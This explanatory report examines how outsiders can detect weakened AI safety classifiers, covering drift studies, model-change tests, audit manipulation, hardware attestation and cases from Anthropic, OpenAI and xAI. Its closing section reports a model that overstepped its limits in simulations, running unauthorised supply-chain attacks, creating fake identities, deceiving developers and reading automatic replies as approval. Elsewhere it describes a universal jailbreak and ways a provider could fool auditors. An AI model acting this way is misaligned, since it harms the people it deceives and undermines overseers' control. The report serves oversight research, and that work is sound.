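Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is one of the clearest documented cases of a drifting classifier. It gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took a public collection of about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020, and scored them again in February 2023.

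The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues reported a drop of 49%, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

This comparison leaves little doubt that the classifier changed, because the texts were identical and Perspective returned its scores directly, with no guarded model between the tester and the classifier. But Perspective's developers retrain it to correct weaknesses and biases, so many of the 10,000 prompts may have been false positives in 2020. Human labels for a random sample of the prompts that changed category would help show whether the new version was weaker or more accurate.

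Perspective's maintainers announced some updates in an online group but warned that scores could change without notice. For one recently published method of making language models less toxic, the main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later. They found no announcement that explained the drop.

The changes also distorted comparisons between models. When the team rescored answers from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, the main toxicity measure changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 places in the ranking. The team advises people who run such benchmarks to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the old results need rescoring too.

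### Other explanations for a change

A chatbot's block rate can change even if the classifier hasn't, partly because the model's answers vary randomly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. On a set of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the two versions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness did not explain most of the 27%.

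Such checks are still uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several outside studies of drift, including this one, and finds that none gives its measurement resolution. If one of these studies found no drift, readers can't tell how much it could have missed.

Staged rollouts, in which a developer applies a new version to only some users or requests at first, make a weakened classifier harder to detect. Suppose a new classifier blocks 90% of harmful prompts instead of 95%, and the system uses it for a random 20% of requests. The overall block rate falls only to 94%, and the tester needs about 8,200 prompts per period to detect the change, instead of the 435 needed if every request used the new classifier. If the developer assigns whole accounts to the new version, a tester with one account sees either the full change or none of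 it. Using several accounts on each surface helps if the tester compares each account with its own earlier results.

A developer who patches the jailbreaks in a probe set raises the measured block rate, even if the classifier has become worse at stopping new jailbreaks. The tester can send some of the prompts only rarely, so that the developer has less opportunity to patch them. This doesn't stop a developer from recognising testers and treating them differently.

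When a system's answers change, a new underlying model is often the hardest explanation to rule out. Chen and colleagues sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and labelled every response by hand. The March version answered 21 of them and the June version answered 5. They thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. But training the model to refuse could have produced the same drop, and their count of direct answers can't distinguish between the two.

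GPT-3.5 seemed to move in the opposite direction, from 2 answers to 8. By the two-proportion test, the change for GPT-4 is clear (z is about 3.4), but the change for GPT-3.5 falls just short of 5% significance (z is about 1.95). Pairing the results by question might settle whether the GPT-3.5 change is significant. If six questions went from refused to answered and none went back, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be about 3%. If seven went from refused to answered and one went back, it would be 7%.

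OpenAI openly offered the March and June versions as different models, so Chen and colleagues weren't testing for a secret change. They also compared only two dates, whereas *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT through daily and monthly queries, which makes it easier to tell when a change happened.

Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. OpenAI can point that name to an updated model, so the reversal can't be attributed to a safety classifier.

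Over longer periods, the old model may no longer be available for comparison. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first test of four models, their providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the access route used in the study. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was about a fifth weaker. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which a provider changes how it serves the same model, for instance by altering safety filters, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model. Users may not be able to tell from a response that either has happened.

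### Checking whether the model changed

Researchers have developed tests for whether a service still runs the same model. If the block rate changes, these tests can help rule out a new model as the cause.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a reference, which can be a published copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The main experiments used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The method counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same token in the same position. If answers match more often within each set than between the sets, the sets probably come from different models. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and see how often a gap that large appears.

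In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting changes such as compression or watermarking. The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven served models that differed from the versions Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

The test is much weaker when only some answers come from a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. They found log probabilities more informative. Some services return these numbers, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token.

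Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. Every hour for over four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the answer. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over 24 requests. They found 37 suspected changes, none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

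The method doesn't reveal what caused a change. When the team asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Anthropic didn't offer log probabilities when Cai and colleagues compared services in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. A small change in the model can break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. To find these prompts, the researchers send many short inputs three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that get different answers. They then send each one 50 times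 to collect reference answers, and later send it a few more times to check for change.

The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. The team used it to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public change log confirms one of them, in which the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The method doesn't work on some services because they hide the start of the model's output.

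Testers also need to know whose service they are checking. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers and found that answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. A reseller that passes the test could still be serving a different model, since the result covers only the prompts in the sample. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tests for resellers that mix genuine and substituted answers, and estimates the substituted share. It is simpler to study safety classifiers through the developer's official service.

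These model tests would probably miss a change to a separate safety classifier. A classifier for biological weapons has no reason to react to the letter "x" or a Wikipedia paragraph, so the answers would look the same if the developer switched it off. But that makes the tests a useful addition to a probe set:

| Model test | Block rate on the probe set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Changed | The developer changed the classifier, its threshold or its rules |
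| Changed | No change | The developer changed the model or the way it runs |
| Changed | Changed | A new model, a changed safeguard or both |
| No change | No change | Nothing changed, or the change was too small or narrow to detect |

If the classifier blocks fewer prompts while the model test shows no change, that is fairly strong evidence that the safeguard changed rather than the model. The evidence is weaker if the two tests ran on different days or through different accounts.

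The search for border inputs might also work for classifiers, though Chauvin and colleagues tested it only on models. Harmless prompts that score just above the blocking threshold should be the first to get through when a developer raises the threshold. A tester could look for prompts that the system blocks on some attempts but not others, then resend them often at little cost. If the system suddenly answered them several times in a row, the tester would have reason to send the full probe set, or to ask someone who is permitted to test harmful prompts to do so.

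Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware instead, which lets an outsider verify what software a provider is running. It reduced the number of tokens their test system could process by less than 3% when there were many simultaneous requests. A developer could in principle use the same technology to prove that it was still running the classifier an evaluator had tested. But outsiders can't get that proof by sending prompts, because the developer has to set up the hardware and let them check it.

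## Could a developer pass outside tests while serving users a weaker system?

A developer could pass outside tests while serving users a weaker system, and a tester who only sends prompts might never find out. The developer runs every computer between the prompt and the answer, so it can send a tester's requests to one system and everyone else's to another. A probe set detects change over time, so it won't reveal the difference if the developer keeps the tester's version constant.

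Suppose Halden has a strict classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests and a cheaper one that blocks 80%. It could run the strict one only for accounts it knows belong to evaluators. Official evaluators are easy to recognise because they often need special arrangements. OpenAI, for example, had to know which accounts belonged to UK AISI's testers so it could exempt them from its bans.

Halden could also recognise the prompts. If an evaluator uses a public test set or last year's questions, Halden can store them and block anything similar. The evaluator then measures a block rate near 100%, while new harmful requests still go to the cheaper classifier. Or Halden could protect its chat app well, invite testers to attack the app, and run the cheaper classifier on the API.

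A staged rollout or a classifier trained on past attacks can mislead a tester in the same way even when the developer is honest. Proving deception therefore requires evidence of what the developer's staff knew, as well as evidence that the tested and deployed systems differed.

### Volkswagen's test mode

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. US regulators measured the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following their published speed patterns. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers had written software to recognise these patterns. The cars met the limit during tests, but on the road the software reduced the emission controls, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed. About 590,000 cars had this software, according to *Learn About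 Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Like a strict classifier, the cars' test mode had drawbacks. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers made the software also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since cars aren't steered during tests on rollers. Volkswagen later installed this change in existing cars and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement, without telling them that it helped the cars detect tests.

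Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing three cars on the road, two of which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for over a year. In 2017, according to the US Department of Justice, it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements.

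The comparison with AI fails mainly because a weakened classifier is harder to detect. The university's researchers could drive a car and measure its emissions themselves, and the software stayed in every car as evidence. An AI developer's classifier runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can replace it without leaving users any evidence of the change. Ordinary driving produces the pollution that regulators want to measure, but ordinary chats contain very few requests for help with weapons, so repeating the road test on a classifier requires someone to send harmful prompts from an ordinary account.

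The cars also had to meet a fixed legal limit, while a classifier's recall depends on the test set. Some differences between testing and normal service are legitimate, such as switching off account bans for testers.

Meta's handling of scam advertisements is a closer parallel, because Meta also controls the system that outsiders examine. Reuters described internal Meta documents about it in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, its staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Meta replied that this wasn't misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Even so, the regulators'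 searches were no longer a fair measure of how many scams remained under other search terms.

Published accounts of Anthropic's demo, Opus 4 and Fable 5, and of OpenAI's work with UK AISI, don't show that either company faked a classifier test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists several audits that went wrong, with examples from social media companies. This doesn't rule out a case at a frontier AI developer, and a successful fake would leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

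Fable 5's hidden limit of June 2026 shows that a developer can treat certain requests differently without the user noticing, although the limit's stated target was not evaluators.

### Auditing someone who can adapt

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in fairness audits, which check whether a system discriminates when it makes yes-or-no decisions. A safety classifier also makes yes-or-no decisions, so much of the reasoning applies to it too.

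*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the operator of a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. It proves that an auditor can't expose the lie from one decision and its explanation, because the operator can always invent an innocent rule that fits a single case. To catch the lie, the auditor needs to find two people who differ only in the forbidden characteristic and get different decisions.

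Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data. Changing an applicant's age, employment, sex/marital status and foreign status together altered the decision 4.25% of the time, and changing only sex/marital status altered it 0.27% of the time. They write that an auditor would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for 99% confidence, but their rates imply about 106 and 1,700. The published numbers match 99.9% confidence.

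Testers can send a safety classifier the same harmful prompt from an evaluator's account and from an ordinary one. If only the evaluator's request gets blocked, the system may be treating the accounts differently.

A developer can also behave honestly during the audit and change the system afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the auditor may repeat old questions, so the new model has to answer them as before. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling.

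In their setting, an audit that covers 10% of each of two groups doesn't constrain a model's decisions about the other 90%. Two models that agree on every audited person can still differ by 1.8 in the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, on a scale from −1 to 1. Similarly, if a classifier blocked every prompt in an audit covering 10% of all possible harmful requests, its recall could later fall to 10% without changing any audited answer. A real test covers a far smaller share, because people can word a harmful request in countless ways.

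In experiments with 500 model configurations on three datasets, more flexible models were generally easier to manipulate, while simple ones could be manipulated much less on the larger datasets. But even without a flexible classifier, a developer can store the audited prompts and their old verdicts in a list, then change how the system handles every other prompt. Repeating an old test therefore gives little protection against a developer that saved the prompts.

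New questions help only if the developer can't predict them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a platform can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset. It also sets out conditions under which an auditor with private knowledge of the correct answers can prevent manipulation.

A developer sometimes needs to alter only a few answers to pass an outside test. In an example from the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, an auditor checks a system's answers for 400 people, 200 from each of two groups. Each altered answer moves one group's acceptance rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two altered answers can hide a disparity of 0.01 between the groups.

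The team proposes hiding from the developer which cases the auditor checks. The auditor and the developer agree on a large pool of cases, and the developer records its answer to every one. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to read some of the answers without revealing which. A developer that wants to hide discrimination has to alter answers across the whole pool, and the auditor can catch these changes with "canaries", cases whose true answers the auditor already knows.

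In one test on reoffending data, the number of altered answers needed rose from 39 to 156. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the developer rose from 68% to 90%. In a test on hate speech data, where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Retrieval takes about 0.12 seconds from a database of one gibibyte (about a billion bytes).

This method would work less well for a safety classifier. Halden would not know which answers the auditor reads, but it would know that an audit was happening, so it could run its strict classifier on the whole pool. It would help if the auditor had already sent some of the same prompts through ordinary accounts and used those results as canaries.

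Another approach is to train a detector for dishonest answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses about 1,500 small models to train and test such a detector. In the experiment, a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. The models take only five numbers as input, so the task is much simpler than spotting a false refusal from a chatbot.

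### Undisclosed test accounts

Testing through accounts the developer doesn't recognise is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. The evaluator sends the same new prompts through an official account and an ordinary one, on every surface the test is meant to cover.

Comparing the accounts doesn't take many prompts if the difference is large. Suppose Halden's strict classifier blocks everything the cheaper one does, plus another 15% of harmful prompts. Out of 60 harmful prompts, about nine should be blocked on the official account but answered on the ordinary one. If Halden treated both accounts alike, nine mismatches would all go in the same direction only about once in 256 tries. The evaluator should also compare two ordinary accounts to see how often results differ when neither gets special treatment.

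A developer that notices the test may ban the evaluator's account before the test is finished. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that ordinary request limits can also stop the test early. The evaluator can spread the prompts over several accounts, but shared payment details or similar wording may link them.

The developer could agree in advance that the evaluator may hold undisclosed accounts and promise not to take action over them later. It would still know that a test was coming, but not which accounts the evaluator was using. Detecting a difference smaller than 15% would also take more prompts, which would make the test easier for the developer to notice.

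### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different code, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A developer can therefore publish a hash to commit itself to a file without revealing the file's contents.

Before an evaluation, Halden could hash three files: its classifier, its settings (including a threshold of 0.62) and its list of 214 exempt customers. It would put the three hashes in a document and publish that document's hash with the date. In March, the evaluator would receive the files, check them against the published hash and test the classifier. In June, an inspector would repeat the check on the files that Halden says it now uses. If Halden had raised the threshold to 0.80, the hashes would no longer match.

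The settings file needs extra protection because its contents are easy to guess. If it contained only a threshold with two decimal places, anyone who saw its hash could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 until one matched. Halden can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping that number secret until the inspection.

The exemption list is a different problem because it changes whenever a customer joins or leaves. With separate hashes, the inspector can still see that the classifier and threshold stayed the same, but has to read the list to find out whether the new exemptions matter.

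A matching hash proves only that Halden still has the old files:

| What Halden does after the test | Do the files it shows the inspector still match? |
|---|---|
| Raises the threshold and shows the new settings file | No |
| Exempts another customer and shows the new list | No |
| Runs the cheaper classifier but shows the old file | Yes |
| Sends some requests straight to the model | Yes |
| Sends flagged requests to a more capable fallback model | Yes |
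| Replaces the guarded model | Yes |

Suppose the committed classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it reads, but Halden lets a random 20% of all requests bypass it. The system then catches only 76% of harmful requests (0.80 × 0.95), even though every committed file still matches. Halden could include its routing software in the commitment, but the inspector would again see a stored copy, so someone with access inside the company would have to check what is running.

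A hash also doesn't reveal how Halden chose the classifier. It could train 50 versions and commit to the one that happened to do best on the evaluator's known prompts. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes this kind of selection from directly editing a model's parameters. An auditor with the training data and code can find direct edits, but selection is harder to catch because retraining the chosen model with the same data and code reveals nothing wrong. For auditors to detect selection, the developer would have to register beforehand how it would choose a model, so that they could check this plan against the data and code.

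### Hardware attestation

With attestation, protected hardware produces a signed statement about the program it is running. This addresses the main weakness of a hash, because a developer who shows one file and runs another on that hardware can be detected. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

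The guardrail program runs in an isolated part of a server on AWS. When the program starts, the hardware calculates the program's hash. The developer then loads its private agent, and the guardrail program controls what goes in and out. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the request and answer. The user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with one calculated from the public code.

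Jin and colleagues tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed statement and the answer. The user's check detected all 210 attempts. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one, mainly because the isolated part needs a lot of memory.

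These figures may not apply to a large AI company, since protected hardware reduced the capacity of Cai and colleagues' system by less than 3% under heavy load. Neither result covers a commercial chatbot with several classifiers, exemptions and fallbacks.

The prototype also left one of the guardrails it tested, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, outside the protected hardware. The program called it through an outside service. The signed statement proves that the program was set up to call this service, but the user still has to trust the service to run the right classifier. To prove that the right classifier ran, a developer would have to run it in protected hardware too.

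Even a perfect attestation wouldn't show that the classifier works well. In the prototype's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their method as proof of safety, partly because a malicious developer could study the public guardrail code and build an agent that gets around it.

Companies such as Anthropic keep their classifiers secret, so users couldn't calculate the expected hash themselves. An evaluator could inspect the classifier privately and publish the hash of the version it tested. Users could then check whether their answers came through that version. The classifier's settings need to be inspected and hashed too. *KNOX* (2026), a design for controlling AI systems with protected hardware, signs the rules for each task together with the request and regulations they came from, so nobody can later substitute more permissive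 rules.

Attestation exposes rerouting only if someone checks. If Halden sent 20% of requests around the protected classifier, those answers would have no valid statement, but most people would never look for one. The software that customers use to call the model could check for a valid statement automatically and reject answers without one. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker or the cloud company to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

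### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust special hardware. Halden would publish its classifier's hash and give the user a proof that the classifier with that hash scored the conversation below the threshold. The user's software could check the proof without seeing the classifier. If that classifier had scored the conversation above the threshold, Halden would have no practical way to produce a valid proof.

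The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Jin and colleagues call it prohibitive and treat protected hardware as the efficient alternative. In a 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues also warn of heavy computation and note that the developer has to cooperate. Neither team measured how much computation the proofs need. Godinot and colleagues review several prototypes, including a 2024 design for audits that keep the model and data secret and a 2025 method for certifying fairness on data received during deployment.

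A smaller classifier might take less computation to prove. If the computation needed for a proof rose in proportion to the number of calculations being proved, a proof for a small separate classifier would take about 21,000 times as much as one for Anthropic's probe. But the probe reads the guarded model's internal activity, so a proof about the probe alone would show only that the developer calculated the score correctly from some set of numbers. To prove that those numbers came from the model while it was answering that user, the developer would have to include the much larger guarded model in the proof.

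Halden could save money by producing a proof only when someone asks. A proof for a harmless answer would reveal little, because Halden could wait until someone asked for it before running the committed classifier. But Halden couldn't produce a valid proof for a harmful answer that the committed classifier would have stopped. An evaluator who got such an answer through an undisclosed account could demand a proof, and Halden would have to explain how the answer got past the classifier it had promised to run.

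## What have documents, evaluators and insiders revealed about changed safeguards?

Most of what the public knows about changed AI safeguards comes from developers' own documents. These can prove that a rule changed, but they seldom include measurements of how well the safeguard worked before and after. Outside evaluators can measure this, though they have often tested a different configuration from the one users received. A company's staff can see both the old and new systems, but the public rarely hears from them directly.

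### Anthropic's security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to narrow the ASL-3 Security Standard, which defines the attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who stole them could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the amendment.

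Before the amendment, the standard explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. The new footnote leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The standard is partly meant to prevent models from helping people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that this threat involves large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they don't affect the risk much. For models that can automate AI research, it worries more about the model sabotaging work inside the company.

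Critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely whatever the thief's motive, and that criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. They also objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. If the term covered everyone with access to systems that process the weights, it might include much of the technical staff.

The amendment weakened the requirement, because Anthropic could now meet the standard without defending against some people the standard had previously covered. But the footnote doesn't show whether Anthropic's actual security changed. The critics suspected that Anthropic lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. The timing fits that suspicion, but Anthropic may instead have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. In its launch announcement, Anthropic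 says it had anticipated needing these protections since Claude Sonnet 3.7 and applied them to Opus 4 proactively. Settling the question would require Anthropic's security assessments from before 14 May, which it has not published.

Anthropic disclosed the change. The company promises in its policy to record every revision in a changelog, and this one is on the last page. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls it "a minor revision" and links a redline, a copy with the changes marked. Obsolete took a different view of the company's conduct in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published around the time of the launch. Someone who followed only the news about Opus 4 could easily have missed the footnote, but anyone who checked the policy could find the old wording, the new wording and the company's reasons.

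Anthropic recorded another retreat in the same changelog. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Its stated reason was that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels.

The largest change is harder to trace. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update yet and point out that the old policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic's page links redlines for the small revisions before and after the rewrite, but none for the rewrite itself. Without one, readers have to find the missing promises themselves or rely on someone else's comparison, though a redline of a completely new text might be unreadable.

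### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the rewritten policy, includes a section on how the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons had changed since its safeguards report of May 2025. It lists five changes:

| Change | Likely effect on protection | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations get exemptions for individual employees, not for everyone (November 2025) | Stronger | How many people lost an exemption |
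| New criteria for judging whether an organisation's work could increase harm (November 2025) | Stronger | Some details, which Anthropic redacted |
| A redacted entry | Unknown | Everything |
| Less emphasis on offline monitoring | Probably weaker detection | When this happened and how much monitoring remained |
| Repeated changes to the classifiers, to make them more robust and cheaper | Unknown | Dates and before-and-after results |

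In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks in use and measure how often new ones appeared. Nine months later, it reported that it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. This was an unusually plain admission that Anthropic had scaled back a safeguard, but readers couldn't tell from the report how long ago it had done so. Anthropic changed course again in June 2026, when it began keeping business customers' Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to detect attacks.

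Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers. That is a sensible precaution, but the company decides which changes are significant, and the report doesn't include the results. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that fixing jailbreaks found by its bug bounty and outside testers took longer than it had hoped. It doesn't say how much longer, so readers can't compare those fixes with the one to ten days that adjustments often took according to the 2025 safeguards report.

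The report also gives figures for exemptions. One major life sciences company could have up to 10,000, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic was also willing to offer its government product without classifiers to any number of authorised users with US security clearance. Readers can compare these figures with those in the next report. An increase to 30,000 exemptions for the life sciences company, for example, would mean that many more people can work without the classifiers.

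The redacted entry shows only that a protection changed, not whether it became stronger or weaker. Anthropic may have a good security reason for the redaction, but it could probably have disclosed the direction of the change without describing the defence. An outside reviewer with the full text could check that direction. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

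### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. In an amended complaint that October, they cited the company's published rules on self-harm and alleged that it had loosened them twice before his death.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing the model Adam used, OpenAI published the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It required the model not to end a conversation about suicidal feelings or change the subject. In February 2025, the family says, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a weaker instruction to take care in risky situations.

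In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which forbid getting around its safeguards. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. OpenAI had also described newer protections, such as parental controls, and had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Much of this reply is about what caused Adam's death. The family could be right that OpenAI's rules became weaker even if a court rejected their claim about the cause.

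Since OpenAI published these rules, anyone can compare the versions and confirm that the wording changed. It is harder to judge whether the change weakened the protection. Dropping an automatic refusal removes a barrier, but a blunt refusal can leave someone in crisis without support, and the 2024 rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The rules also describe only what OpenAI wanted its models to do. Finding out whether protection weakened in practice would require running the models from before and after each change through the same conversations, including very long ones, and having experts in suicide prevention judge the answers.

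A lawsuit can help because a court can order a company to hand over internal tests and messages. Anthropic's critics could not force it to do so in May 2025. Until such evidence appears or a court decides the facts, the complaint's account of OpenAI's motives is an allegation. OpenAI had published the 2024 and 2025 rules in its Model Spec, but few parents whose children used ChatGPT would have known that the document existed.

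### The change to Grok's instructions

On the day Anthropic amended its footnote, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it had bypassed the company's review process.

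xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also said it would stop employees from changing a prompt without review and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Users noticed the change within hours because the new instruction produced odd answers in ordinary conversations, and xAI then confirmed it. If an employee had deleted an instruction not to help with weapons, most users would have seen nothing unusual. xAI's statement is good evidence that the prompt changed, since the admission was embarrassing, but it is weaker evidence about who was responsible, because xAI didn't name the person or publish its investigation.

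When a company publishes a prompt with a dated history, anyone can see which words it added or removed. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, readers could see that its published prompt had included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and that xAI then deleted the line. But xAI attributed the episode to an update, active for 16 hours, in other code that fed into the bot. Readers could not have discovered that update from the published prompt alone, and they can't confirm from it that the live system uses the same text.

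### The final check on GPT-5.5's safeguards

Evaluators can test how a safeguard performs, which documents can only describe, but the version they test may not be the one that launches. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026, contains a clear example.

UK AISI attacked the model's cyber safeguards before launch and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks where the model used software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

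The safeguards therefore changed after the test, and OpenAI intended the changes to strengthen them. The evidence that they became stronger comes from OpenAI itself, which reports in the card that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the configuration also blocked the jailbreak UK AISI had found. Even if it did, UK AISI might have found another in six more hours.

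No independent party had confirmed the repair by the time OpenAI wrote the card, though this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 launched with weak safeguards. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the missing check, because most readers would otherwise have assumed that UK AISI had approved the final version.

The card describes similar gaps elsewhere. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of the model with the biological content filters switched off. Because these versions differed slightly from the deployed model, SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model and report any differences. In its introduction to the card, updated on 24 April, OpenAI (2026) says it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computation per answer. It tested Pro separately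 where it thought the setting might make a material difference.

### Tests with the classifiers off

Some of the most widely reported tests of OpenAI's models did not test their safety classifiers. In September 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

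Astra created fake identities, deceived software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. After the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

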